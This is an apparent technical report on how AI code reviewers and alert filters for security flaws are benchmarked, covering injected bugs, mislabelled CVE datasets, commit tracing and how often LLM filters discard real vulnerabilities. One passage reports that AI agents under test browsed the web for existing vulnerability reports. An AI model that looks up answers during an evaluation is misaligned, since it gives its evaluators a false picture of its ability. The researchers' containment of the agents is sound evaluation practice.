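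Magma, a benchmark for fuzzers, puts real bugs back into later versions of the programs that once had them. These bugs arose naturally, but their number depends on how many bugs people have already found.

The sixth SATE exercise tested directly whether injected bugs resemble natural ones. Its material included an old version of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, with 49 bugs from public reports and 26 that NIST had added. Eleven analysers took part. Three found none of the bugs, and the others did as follows:

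| Analyser | Share of natural bugs found | Share of injected bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% |
| B | 16% | 19% |
| K | 10% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% |
| E | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% |

On average, these eight found 29% of the injected bugs and 9% of the natural ones. The ranking also changed. F found the most injected bugs but only one natural bug, so someone choosing an analyser by its injected-bug score would have picked one of the worst at finding natural bugs. The samples are small, but no analyser found a larger share of the natural bugs than of the injected ones.

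The gap would have been even wider without a design mistake. Nine of the injected bugs added a large offset to a valid pointer, and static analysis can rarely detect that the resulting address is invalid. F found no bugs in the most difficult class, which included these nine, so it found 11 of the other 17 injected bugs, or 65%.

Delaitre and colleagues attribute the difference partly to complexity, since the injected bugs were simpler on average. In DSpace, all 12 injected bugs were simple and 12 of the 18 natural ones were not, but most analysers found similar shares of both. Two were much better at distinguishing buggy code from repaired code when the bug was injected. If a reviewer finds planted flaws more easily than natural ones, using planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones it misses will give too low a number.

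Other injected bugs had faults that a score would not reveal. In the learning platform Sakai, the flawed code pasted user input into a database query, while the repaired code used a prepared statement, a method that keeps input separate from the command. An analyser could tell the two apart by the method name alone. A better repair would have kept the unsafe method and filtered the input. In the database engine SQLite, at least 10 of the 30 bugs depended on a variable that no attacker could control. A reviewer that correctly dismissed them for that reason would have been marked wrong under the labels.

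Artificial code isn't always easier to analyse. The same exercise used programs with hand-planted bugs that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had commissioned for a hacking contest between machines. Analysers that found anything caught only 1% to 13% of the bugs in a sample. One likely reason is that the programs used their own functions for memory and text instead of the standard ones that analysers recognise. Analyser C, the best on Wireshark, was comparatively weak on these programs.

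### What controlled suites can measure

Synthetic suites can be useful even if they don't predict how well a tool performs on real software. In slides for the security conference AppSec USA (2011), the Center for Assured Software contrasted its tests with SATE's use of natural code. The Center knew where each flawed or harmless construct was meant to be and what type it represented. A tester with that knowledge can find out which ability a tool lacks.

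*Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation* describes two kinds of test. "Breadth" tests use very simple code and vary only the functions that read or use the data. If an analyser flags text that goes from the input function scanf to the output function printf, but not text that goes from fgets to printf, it probably doesn't recognise fgets as a source. "Depth" tests make the route from source to sink more complex, to find where the analyser can no longer trace it. For C and C++, 210 breadth tests covered 103 CWE entries, and 201 depth tests covered only ten. A tool can do well on one set and badly on the other, so averaging the two scores would hide why it fails.

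BenchmarkTest00171 works in the same way. A wrong answer suggests that the tool can't distinguish between two map keys, especially if it correctly judges the matching program with a tainted value. On a large real program, a wrong answer could have dozens of causes.

Fixed suites also help to catch regressions, where a tool loses an ability after an update. Suppose the maker of an AI reviewer replaces its model and the number of flags on customers' code drops by half. The drop is hard to interpret because the code has also changed. On a fixed suite, the code and labels stay the same, so if recall on SQL injection falls from 95% to 80% consistently across repeated runs, the new version has become worse at finding those cases.

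Failure on a controlled suite is therefore more informative than success. A reviewer that misses a simple SQL injection in one page of code probably has a gap that its maker should fix, but one that finds every such case may still miss most of the bugs in a program like Wireshark.

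## Datasets built from real CVEs and their labelling problems

To test a reviewer on mistakes that programmers really made, researchers use public vulnerability records. A CVE entry describes a flaw in words but doesn't mark it in the code, so researchers usually derive the labels from the repair:

1. Take a CVE entry from a public database, such as the US National Vulnerability Database, and find the fixing commit, the code change that repaired the flaw.
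2. List the functions that this commit changed.
3. Label the old version of each changed function vulnerable and the new version safe.
4. Label the functions that the commit left alone safe too.

BigVul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions, follows this method and labels 5.8% of them vulnerable. Devign labels 46% of its 27,318 functions vulnerable. It uses commits that were found by searching commit messages for security keywords and then checked by people, instead of starting from CVEs.

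### How the labels go wrong

A fixing commit often contains more than the fix. To stop a buffer overflow, a programmer may add a size parameter to one function and then have to edit every function that calls it. The labelling method marks all those callers as vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable and judged 61 of the labels wrong. In 29 cases the function had changed only to accommodate the real fix, in 19 the edit was unrelated (a new comment, for example), and in 13 the dataset was using the wrong commit.

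*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) report similar audits. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team considered correct. The BigVul and DiverseVul figures in the Ding column come from an earlier audit.

| Dataset | Croft | Ding | Risse |
|---|---|---|---|
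| BigVul | 54% | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 60% | 65% |

The samples were small (50 to 100 functions), and the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and they also accepted unclear cases. Ding and colleagues rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions. So experts disagree about what counts as a vulnerable function, even when they can see the fix.

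Duplicates are a problem for models that learn from these datasets. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul also appeared in its training data, identical except for spacing. In CVEfixes, the figure was 18.9%. Random splits can also put the repaired version of a function in the training data and the older, vulnerable version in the test data.

The effect of near-copies on scores varies by dataset. Croft and colleagues removed test functions that had near-copies in the training data and measured the correlation between a model's predictions and the labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The correlation stayed at 0.83 on BigVul but fell from 0.77 to 0.14 on D2A, which labels a flag as a real flaw if it disappears after a bug fix. Like the "golden features" data, D2A has a doubtful labelling rule and repeated flags.

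The flaw may also lie outside the function that the programmer edited. According to a study that Risse and colleagues cite, about a quarter of vulnerabilities are repaired in a different function from the one where the failure occurs. A reviewer that correctly points to the failing code gets no credit if the label is on the repaired function.

"Safe" labels are even less reliable because they only mean that nobody has reported a flaw. Croft and colleagues found identical BigVul functions with opposite labels. A function was labelled safe when a commit fixed something else in the same file, and the same code was added again as vulnerable after someone reported a flaw in it. If a reviewer had spotted that flaw in the first copy, it would have been counted as a false positive.

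Language models may also have seen the answers, since the CVE entry, the fix and often a working exploit are public. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, chose recent flaws in four WordPress plugins to reduce this risk. In preliminary runs, some AI agents went online and found the existing vulnerability reports, so the researchers told the agents not to browse. Yang and colleagues used a technical barrier, which is safer than an instruction. They ran their reviewers in containers that had no version history and could connect only to the model provider.

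A CVE exists only for a flaw that someone found after release, and better labelling can't fix this last problem. If a project runs CodeQL on every change, its programmers fix much of what CodeQL flags before release, and those flaws never get a CVE. The project's CVEs will then make CodeQL's recall on new code look worse than it is. But the CVEs also leave out flaws too subtle for anyone to find, which makes every tool look better than it is.

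### Recall of older analysers on real code

Testing a tool on known flaws can still show that it misses some. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three popular static bug detectors, including Google's Error Prone, on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. Together, the detectors found 27 of the bugs and missed about 95%. The bugs were of all kinds, so this isn't a miss rate for vulnerabilities.

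In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner ran five free analysers and a commercial one on 27 C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 111 were reinserted bugs from Magma, and the rest came from old versions of the Binutils tools and the media program FFmpeg. The researchers first checked that the vulnerable code was still present after compilation, since a tool can't find a flaw in code that the build settings have removed.

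The analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, with the 47% coming from the most lenient scoring. Combining analysers reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but the share of functions flagged rose by about 15 percentage points. Earlier evaluations on artificial programs had often reported detection rates of around 80%. Infer, one of the six analysers, had found 79% of the flaws in four categories of Juliet.

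*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that nearly all evaluations used custom benchmarks. Only 11.8% of the analysers were claimed to have found at least one exploitable vulnerability.

### PrimeVul and the fall in scores

Machine-learning researchers were meanwhile reporting high scores on BigVul and Devign. Ding and colleagues built a stricter dataset, PrimeVul, to find out how much of this success was real. They merged BigVul with three similar datasets, removed duplicates, and labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of these conditions:

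- It was the only function that the fixing commit changed.
- The description in the National Vulnerability Database named it.
- The description named its file, and it was the only function the commit changed there.

In samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule were correct, as were 92% of those from the other two. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. The oldest 80% are for training and the newest 10% for testing, so a model isn't trained on code newer than the code it is tested on.

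StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored as follows. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and the last column is the share of pairs in which the model judged both correctly.

| Training data | Test data | F1 | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 2.3% |

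The paper's summary emphasises the fall in F1 from 68% to 3%, but part of it comes from training on one dataset and testing on another. When the model was both trained and tested on PrimeVul, F1 was 18%. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%, against 5.8% in BigVul as a whole), which lowers F1 even if the model is equally good at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. The results on pairs, which don't depend on how rare vulnerable functions are, also collapsed.

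GPT-4, a larger model, did little better. When told to reason step by step, it got both versions right in 13% of pairs, compared with 23% for random guessing, and called both versions vulnerable in 54%. These results are for models from early 2024. Newer models do much better on a different task that gives them access to the whole repository. The best model Yang and colleagues tested on that task found 78% of the target flaws.

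PrimeVul achieves accurate labels by narrowing its selection. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) notes that the dataset deliberately excludes fixes that change several functions. The remaining flaws are those that fit most neatly inside one function, so a reviewer's recall on them may not carry over to flaws that span several files.

### Can anyone label a single function?

Ding and colleagues suspected that researchers who show a model one function and ask whether it is vulnerable "may be asking an impossible question". Risse and colleagues developed this objection into a full argument and found that 88% of 81 papers on machine-learning vulnerability detection in leading venues asked the question this way.

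One example of a labelling problem comes from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. A function divides the size of an array by "num_splits", the number of pieces the caller wants. If num_splits is zero, the program crashes, and this flaw has a CVE. But the same function would be harmless if every caller checked for zero first, so the correct label depends on code that the model isn't given.

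To learn how common this is, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul label vulnerable. They confirmed 151 as vulnerable and judged that none of these could be recognised as such without information from outside the function, usually about the arguments it receives or the functions it calls. They then tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each of 90 functions labelled "safe" vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

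If a function's text doesn't determine its label, high scores must come from something else. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published system had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best had 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11 against 0.48, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain every result.

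The result of 151 out of 151 partly reflects a strict standard. Many C functions crash if a caller passes a bad pointer, so a researcher who demands certainty will rarely find it by looking at one function alone. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a similar question, and it judged that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (72%) needed evidence from outside the function. A model could also give a useful estimate of a function's risk without being certain. However, a score against yes-or-no labels doesn't show whether the estimate comes from understanding the flaw or from the code's vocabulary.

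Researchers have responded to this objection in several ways. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) accepts it and has its system report potential vulnerabilities that depend on the surrounding code. For the TensorFlow function, a report might read "this crashes if a caller passes zero". The paper scores the system by recall on known vulnerabilities and by the average number of findings a person must read to confirm one.

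Others give the model more code. *VULPO* (2025) describes a flaw in a Linux driver that uses a function's result without checking whether it is null. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently classified the code as safe when given only the driver's function. It found the flaw when also given the called functions, which show that the result can be null when memory runs out. However, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* found that simply adding context did not solve the problem.

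A third group still classifies single functions but tests whether the classification changes after the repair, as *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) does. Comparing the vulnerable and repaired versions exposes models that rely on vocabulary, because the two versions share most of their words. It doesn't resolve the objection to classifying functions in isolation, since the old version may still be harmless if the calling code uses it safely.

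AI reviewers that can search the repository largely avoid the problem because they can look up a function's callers. The problem returns when researchers score such a reviewer against labels on single functions.

### Finding the change that introduced the flaw

A pull request reviewer encounters a vulnerability when it enters the code, often years before the fix. Testing reviewers under these conditions requires the commit that introduced the vulnerability, which CVE databases don't record. Some benchmark developers instead reverse the fix and present the result as a new pull request. This makes the task artificial because the change is centred on the flaw. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced 100 cases by hand and found that the fix averaged 39 lines, while the introducing change averaged 253.

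JitVul, a dataset by Yildiz and colleagues (2025), pairs functions from the commits that introduced 879 CVEs with their repaired versions. However, it scores a yes-or-no label for each function rather than a review of the whole change.

The standard method for tracing a fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw is SZZ, which dates from 2005 and is named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It uses the version history to find the commit that last changed each line the fix deleted or modified. This assumes that the repaired lines are the ones that introduced the flaw. If the fix only adds a missing check, SZZ has no lines to trace.

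SZZ also stops too early when someone has moved the code. Lu and colleagues cite pac4j, a Java security library that accepted unsigned identity tokens. One commit introduced the flaw in August 2016, another moved the code to a new file in November 2018, and a third fixed it in December 2021. Two newer versions of SZZ, V-SZZ and LLM4SZZ, both identified the 2018 move as the source of the flaw. A test built on that result would penalise a reviewer for not flagging the move, even though it introduced no new flaw.

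On the *VICBench* cases, LLM4SZZ reached an F1 of 40%, and V-SZZ reached 33% on the 40 Java and C++ cases. The task is hard for people too. Lu and colleagues had a programmer and an AI agent trace each flaw independently, and the two chose the same commit in 71 of 100 cases. A second person settled the other 29.

AI agents have since improved the tracing. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, gave an agent the fix and the history of every file it touched. The agent picks out short phrases, such as the name of a misused function, and searches the old commits for them. This also works for fixes that only add lines. On Linux kernel bugs, the F1 score was 0.81, up from 0.64 with LLM4SZZ. On fixes made after the model's training period, the best combination of agent and model reached 0.86.

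Risse and Böhme examined all 13 failures from one configuration of the agent on 100 recent fixes. In four cases the bug had entered through a file that the fix didn't touch, so the agent never saw the right commit. In three others the developers' record of the introducing commit looked doubtful. The kernel data cover bugs of all kinds, but results on vulnerabilities are now similar. *TraceVIC* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.85 on four C and C++ projects that its system had not been trained on. At this accuracy, a dataset built from unchecked answers would still contain many wrong introducing commits.

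Yang and colleagues therefore checked most of their cases by running an exploit. They built three versions of the program and gave each the same malicious input. The attack had to fail before the introducing change, succeed after it, and fail again after the repair. With an exploit for the pac4j flaw, this test would expose the wrong answer, because the attack would work both before and after the 2018 move.

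Replay also demonstrates that code is vulnerable instead of relying on someone's judgement, which answers the objection about callers for the replayed flaw. It is laborious, however, because old versions may no longer build and some flaws depend on timing. Of Yang and colleagues' 265 cases, 217 passed mechanical checks, mostly replay, and people judged the other 48. Replay is easiest for memory errors because a sanitizer (a tool that detects illegal memory access while the program runs) can confirm them. A missing permission check may cause no crash, so the tester has to define what a successful attack looks like. A dataset that accepted only replayed flaws would therefore contain too many memory errors.

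### What each kind of data can establish

Artificial suites and real code support different conclusions about recall and false alarms:

| Test material | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial programs | Exact for the planted flaws, often too high for natural ones | Exact for the suite's harmless programs, which are unlike most ordinary code |
| Known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions | Measurable for flaws that people have found | Shows only whether the tool still reports the flaw after its repair |
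| Current versions of real projects | Unknown | Measurable as a share of flags, if someone checks the flags |

Treating all unlabelled real code as harmless does not reliably fill the gap in the second row, because some of that code may have flaws that nobody has found. PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 "safe" ones. If one in 200 of the safe ones had an undiscovered flaw, there would be 126 more vulnerable functions. A perfect reviewer would flag all 821 and have a measured precision of 85%, while a reviewer that missed those 126 and flagged only the other 695 would score 100%.

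Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, avoid this by measuring recall and false alarms on separate material. They measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code found more of them than specialised AI detectors and traditional analysers did. For false alarms, they ran the tools on 24 active projects and examined 6,442 of the warnings. Codex did most of the labelling, and people checked samples of its work.

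About 92% of those warnings were false, but the share varied widely between tools. The lowest for any tool was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java.

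## How many real vulnerabilities an alert filter dismisses

An AI filter that dismisses most of an analyser's false alarms saves people a lot of reading, but it may also dismiss real vulnerabilities. True-positive retention, the share of correct flags the filter keeps, measures that loss.

A dismissal is also harder to justify than a warning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one run of the program that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug, but a dismissal is correct only if no possible run triggers it. A model can write a plausible explanation for a dismissal without having ruled out such a run.

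### Three agent frameworks on the OWASP Benchmark

Xiong and Zhang measured how many false alarms language models removed and how many real flaws they wrongly dismissed. Together, their four analysers had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs in the OWASP Benchmark. They asked three language models whether each of the analysers' flags on the benchmark was a real vulnerability or a false alarm. Each model worked alone and inside three agent frameworks. OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model search the code over many steps, while Aider had the model answer in a single round.

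The table shows the share of harmless programs that still had a flag after filtering.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.0% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| Aider | 14.3% | 13.2% | 20.3% |
| OpenHands | 14.9% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent | 6.3% | 13.1% | 14.1% |

The best setup, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, often succeeded by opening other files. For example, one program has an insecure encryption mode as a fallback, and Claude without SWE-agent called the program vulnerable. With SWE-agent, Claude found the configuration file, which sets a secure mode. DeepSeek did better without SWE-agent, because during the agent's longer search it began reporting other problems, such as missing cookie settings, instead of judging the flag.

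Xiong and Zhang then ran the best setup on the 1,415 vulnerable programs. It finished 1,411 of them and labelled 314 as false alarms, a miss rate of 22.25%. They didn't repeat this test for the other eleven setups, so the table above ranks those by false alarms alone.

The miss rate varied sharply by weakness type:

| Weakness type | Vulnerable programs | Dismissed as false alarms |
|---|---|---|
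| SQL injection | 272 | 1.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 246 | 0.4% |
| Command injection | 126 | 2.4% |
| LDAP and XPath injection | 42 | 0% |
| Weak cryptography | 130 | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 129 | 84.5% |
| Trust boundary violation | 83 | 77.1% |
| Cookie without the "secure" flag | 36 | 50.0% |

These rates imply that the last four types, which make up 27% of the vulnerable programs, account for about 289 of the 314 dismissals. The filter dismissed about 2.4% of the other vulnerable programs.

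For an injection flaw, the model can follow the attacker's text through the code, but to recognise a weak hash it has to know which algorithms are outdated and decide whether that matters in this code. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may have dismissed some weak-hash alerts as mere best-practice advice, and others because it assumed protections that don't exist. Assuming those protections is an error, but treating an alert as best-practice advice is partly defensible, since the benchmark's labels mark weaknesses that may not be exploitable. A company whose rules forbid outdated algorithms would still lose the alerts about them.

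### Fifty real alerts

Xiong and Zhang also tested the twelve setups on their 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, of which 19 were correct and 31 false. GPT-5 with OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate of any setup. However, the real alerts it wrongly dismissed made up 25.0% of all alerts, while those it kept made up 12.5%, so it dismissed two thirds of the real ones, or 12 of 18.

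The table below converts their percentages to counts and is sorted by F1. The totals differ because some setups have results for fewer than 50 alerts. The row for dismissing everything was added for this report.

| Setup | False alarms removed | Real alerts dismissed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Aider | 93% | 8 of 14 | 83.3 |
| Claude, Aider | 77% | 4 of 19 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 89% | 9 of 19 | 80.6 |
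| GPT-5, OpenHands | 93% | 12 of 18 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 86% | 8 of 14 | 80.0 |
| Claude, OpenHands | 68% | 2 of 19 | 77.8 |
| *Dismissing every alert* | 100% | 19 of 19 | 76.5 |
| Claude, SWE-agent | 64% | 5 of 19 | 70.6 |
| Claude alone | 61% | 5 of 19 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek, Aider | 55% | 2 of 19 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek alone | 68% | 11 of 19 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek, SWE-agent | 52% | 2 of 19 | 65.2 |
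| DeepSeek, OpenHands | 39% | 0 of 19 | 55.8 |

The setup with the highest F1 dismissed more than half of the real alerts, and the one that dismissed none of them had the lowest F1. A filter that dismissed every alert would have a higher F1 than six of the twelve setups. This happens because F1 is calculated here with false alarms as the positive class, so precision is the share of dismissals that were right and recall is the share of false alarms dismissed. When most alerts are false, a filter that dismisses freely scores well on both.

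The individual figures are rough because there are so few alerts. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 with OpenHands runs from about 44% to 84% of real alerts lost. DeepSeek lost none of its 19 real alerts, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 15%. One annotator assigned most of the labels. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Results were much better in a third test. Xiong and Zhang took 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects whose flaws were fixed after Claude Sonnet 4's training, and two people labelled the alerts independently. Claude with SWE-agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and one of the 28 correct alerts. CodeQL's rules for these projects also cover things like unused code, so some of the correct alerts may not be vulnerabilities.

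The same model in the same framework kept 78% of the real alerts on the benchmark, 74% on the Java projects and 96% on the C and C++ projects. Retention depends on the kinds of alert a filter receives, so a single retention figure can't describe a filter in general.

### Results from other filters

*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of real alerts on the OWASP Benchmark. Semgrep, using different rules from Xiong and Zhang's, flagged 1,273 vulnerable and 560 harmless programs. The model Qwen 3.5 Plus then reviewed the flags and removed 496 of the 560 false alarms, along with 40 of the 1,273 real alerts.

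Semgrep flagged 1,273 of the 1,415 vulnerabilities (90.0% recall), and the filter kept 1,233 of those 1,273 (96.9% retention). End-to-end recall was the product of the two rates, 87.1% (1,233 / 1,415). Multiplying the rates works only if retention is measured on flags the scanner raised, since a filter may do better or worse on other flaws.

The paper also says that the filter misclassified 48 real trust boundary violations, in which a program stores untrusted data where other code expects trusted data. That can't be right if the filter lost only 40 real alerts in total. According to the recall figures for this category, Semgrep found 68 of the benchmark's 83 such flaws, and 35 remained after filtering. The 48 missing flaws therefore include 15 that Semgrep never flagged. The filter lost the other 33, nearly half of the trust boundary violations it received, compared with 7 of the 1,205 other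 real alerts. Precision in the category rose from 72% to 100%.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that evaluations of such pipelines measure only the end result. Without Semgrep's own recall, nobody could tell which stage had lost those 48 flaws.

Part of the filter's high retention comes from alerts the model never evaluated. If a call to the model fails, QASecClaw keeps every alert in that batch of 15 files. Ameen and colleagues report that this happened to 10 to 15 of about 122 batches. The rule is sensible because a network error would otherwise delete real alerts.

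In Du and colleagues' tests at Tencent, the LLM4PFA filter removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. It kept 75% to 88% of the 105 real bugs, depending on the model, which means it dismissed 13 to 26 of them. Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90%, so Du and colleagues recommend using LLM4PFA to replace one of the company's two rounds of manual review, but not both.

*ZeroFalse* gives the model the data-flow path that CodeQL reported, along with guidance for the weakness type. On the OWASP Benchmark, none of the ten models it tested kept more than 90% of the real alerts. On alerts from seven real projects, GPT-5 kept 91% of the real ones, far more than in Xiong and Zhang's test. The prompts and alerts both differed, so it's unclear which explains the improvement. Judging by its recall and F1, GPT-5's precision on these alerts was close to 100%, even though it dismissed about 9% of the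 real ones.

*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a harder test with more false alarms. Its true alerts are 299 locations of recent CVEs, and its false ones are 2,438 Semgrep findings. Across twelve combinations of model and agent, the agents kept 24% to 87% of the true alerts. Semgrep may never have flagged the CVE locations, so these figures are not strictly retention and can't be multiplied by Semgrep's recall. Some of the findings labeled false may also be real vulnerabilities. In a separate test, a simple classifier's predictions, based on superficial differences between the two sources, correlated more strongly with the labels (0.26) than the best AI agent's had (0.15).

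The best results come from Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*. They ran each model several times on the same alert and checked whether the verdicts agreed. On all three of their test suites, the filter flagged at least 98% of the real bugs for repair or manual attention and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms. The model o4-mini could often identify programs from one suite, Juliet, even from sanitised code, so they rely mainly on a second suite, FormAI, for which they made their own unpublished labels. Real projects may be harder because their code is spread over many files.

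The next table lists the results for which the class balance is known. It shows false alarms removed as a share of the false alerts in each set.

| Data and filter | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | False alarms removed | Real alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP programs, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | about 2,700 | 52% | 94% | 78% |
| OWASP programs, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1,833 | 69% | 89% | 97% |
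| Java projects, GPT-5 with OpenHands | 48 | 38% | 93% | 33% |
| C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 50 | 56% | 95% | 96% |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA | 433 | 24% | 94–98% | 75–88% |
| CVEs and Semgrep findings, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,737 | 11% | 65% | 58% |

### Why accuracy and agreement can hide the loss

Accuracy is the share of a filter's verdicts that match the labels analysts assigned. At Tencent, an older machine-learning classifier called LineVul reached 76% accuracy by dismissing all 433 alarms, 76% of which were false. Du and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the company's alarms are false, so the same useless filter would agree with analysts more than 90% of the time in daily use.

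Among Feiglin and Dar's twelve setups, the one with the highest accuracy (68%) had the lowest retention (24%). Dismissing every alert would have given an accuracy of 89%.

They also report a score called F2, which is meant to count a missed vulnerability more heavily than a false alarm, but the published numbers match the formula for F0.5, which counts false alarms more heavily. With the correct formula, the two best setups score about 0.39, barely above the 0.38 for keeping every alert.

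Agreement with human reviewers can also mislead because analysts make some of the same mistakes as models. Li and colleagues describe a bug in an Android audio driver that both an AI filter and human reviewers had dismissed. The driver reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it as the limit for writing to an array of 16 items. The number is a 64-bit integer that can be negative, and the driver shortens it to 32 bits after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is below 16, but it becomes 17 when shortened, so the driver writes past the end of the array. A comparison with the human verdict would have counted the filter's dismissal of this vulnerability as correct.

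### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a filter estimates the probability p that an alert is real. Inspecting the alert costs c, and dismissing a real one costs L on average, counting later repairs and any damage from an attack. If inspection reliably recognises real flaws, the team should keep the alert whenever the expected loss from dismissing it exceeds the cost of looking:

p × L > c, or p > c / L

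If an inspection takes 15 minutes, a typical time at Tencent, and missing a vulnerability is as bad as losing 50 hours of work, the threshold is 0.25 / 50 = 0.5%, so the filter should dismiss an alert only if the chance that it is real is below 1 in 200. A filter that dismisses every alert it labels "probably false" in effect uses a threshold of 50%, which would be right only if missing a vulnerability were no worse than doing two inspections.

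The rule requires probabilities that are accurate at the low end, so that about one in 200 of the alerts rated 0.5% is real. Most of the filters described here return only a verdict. As a crude substitute, a team can run the filter several times and dismiss an alert only if every run labels it false. This catches random mistakes but not ones that a model makes every time. Feiglin and Dar found that different models also share mistakes, tending to be all correct or all wrong about the same alert.

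A team can also judge a finished filter by its overall results. A filter that dismisses D alerts, of which M are real, saves D inspections and misses M vulnerabilities. It is worthwhile only if D × c > M × L, where c is the effort of inspecting one alert and L is the loss from missing one vulnerability. The loss from a missed vulnerability must therefore be less than the effort of D / M inspections. QASecClaw dismissed 536 alerts, 40 of them real, so its limit is about 13 inspections, or little more than three hours of work, and almost any serious vulnerability causes a greater loss.

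However, that result depends heavily on the share of alerts in the benchmark that are real. If the filter kept the same rates on a list where only one alert in ten was real, it would dismiss about 255 alerts for each real one it lost, and the limit would rise to about 64 hours.

The threshold can also differ by weakness type. If QASecClaw had left trust boundary violations unfiltered, it would have kept 33 more real alerts and 26 more false alarms. This exception is easy to pick after seeing the results, so a team would need to test it on new alerts.

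### When a filter is worth its losses

The calculation so far assumes that, without a filter, someone would inspect every alert, but often nobody has the time. If a team can inspect only 200 alerts from a list of 1,000, of which 100 are real, and picks them at random, it will find about 20 real flaws. A filter with QASecClaw's rates would shorten the list to about 200 alerts, 97 of them real, and the team could read them all. The filter would dismiss three real alerts, while picking at random would leave about 80 unread.

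Even at the rates of GPT-5 with OpenHands, the filter would help this team find about 33 real flaws instead of 20. The team would finish reading the remaining 93 alerts with time left for another 107. If the filter had deleted the dismissed alerts, the team couldn't use that time to look for the 67 real ones among them. Moving doubtful alerts to the bottom of the list keeps most of the benefit and lets people continue for as long as they have time.

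The model's explanations can help even when a person makes the decision. Du and colleagues report that these explanations cut the time to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to 3.

A filter can also dismiss fewer alerts and lose very few real vulnerabilities. In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that recreates the conditions around the flagged code. A static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model, then works out every value the variables could take and checks whether the reported error can occur. EVIDENT rejects the model's program if the program restricts the attacker's input, for instance by assuming that a number lies between 0 and 16, or bypasses part of the reported path. It dismisses a warning only if the program passes these checks and the analyser rules out the error.

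The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, it removed 102 of the 160 false alarms (64%) and kept all 40 bugs, including the one in the audio driver. Filters that left the verdict to GPT-5.5 were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall but dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs, so a newer model alone didn't stop filters from dismissing real bugs.

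The filter dismissed none of 40 real bugs, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers had also debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. An analysis costs about $0.50 and runs unattended for ten minutes, roughly as long as one round of manual inspection takes at Tencent.

All these retention figures come from alerts that someone had already labelled. A team filtering alerts from its own code has no such labels, but if it keeps the dismissed alerts, it can have people check a random sample.

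## Whether a reviewer identifies the right flaw before merge

Unlike an alert filter, an AI reviewer on a pull request has to find the flaw itself, so anyone who tests it needs a rule for what counts as finding it. Researchers use three:

- Verdict: the reviewer blocks the vulnerable change.
- Location: the reviewer reports a problem in the file, function or line that holds the flaw.
- Root cause: the reviewer explains what makes the code unsafe.

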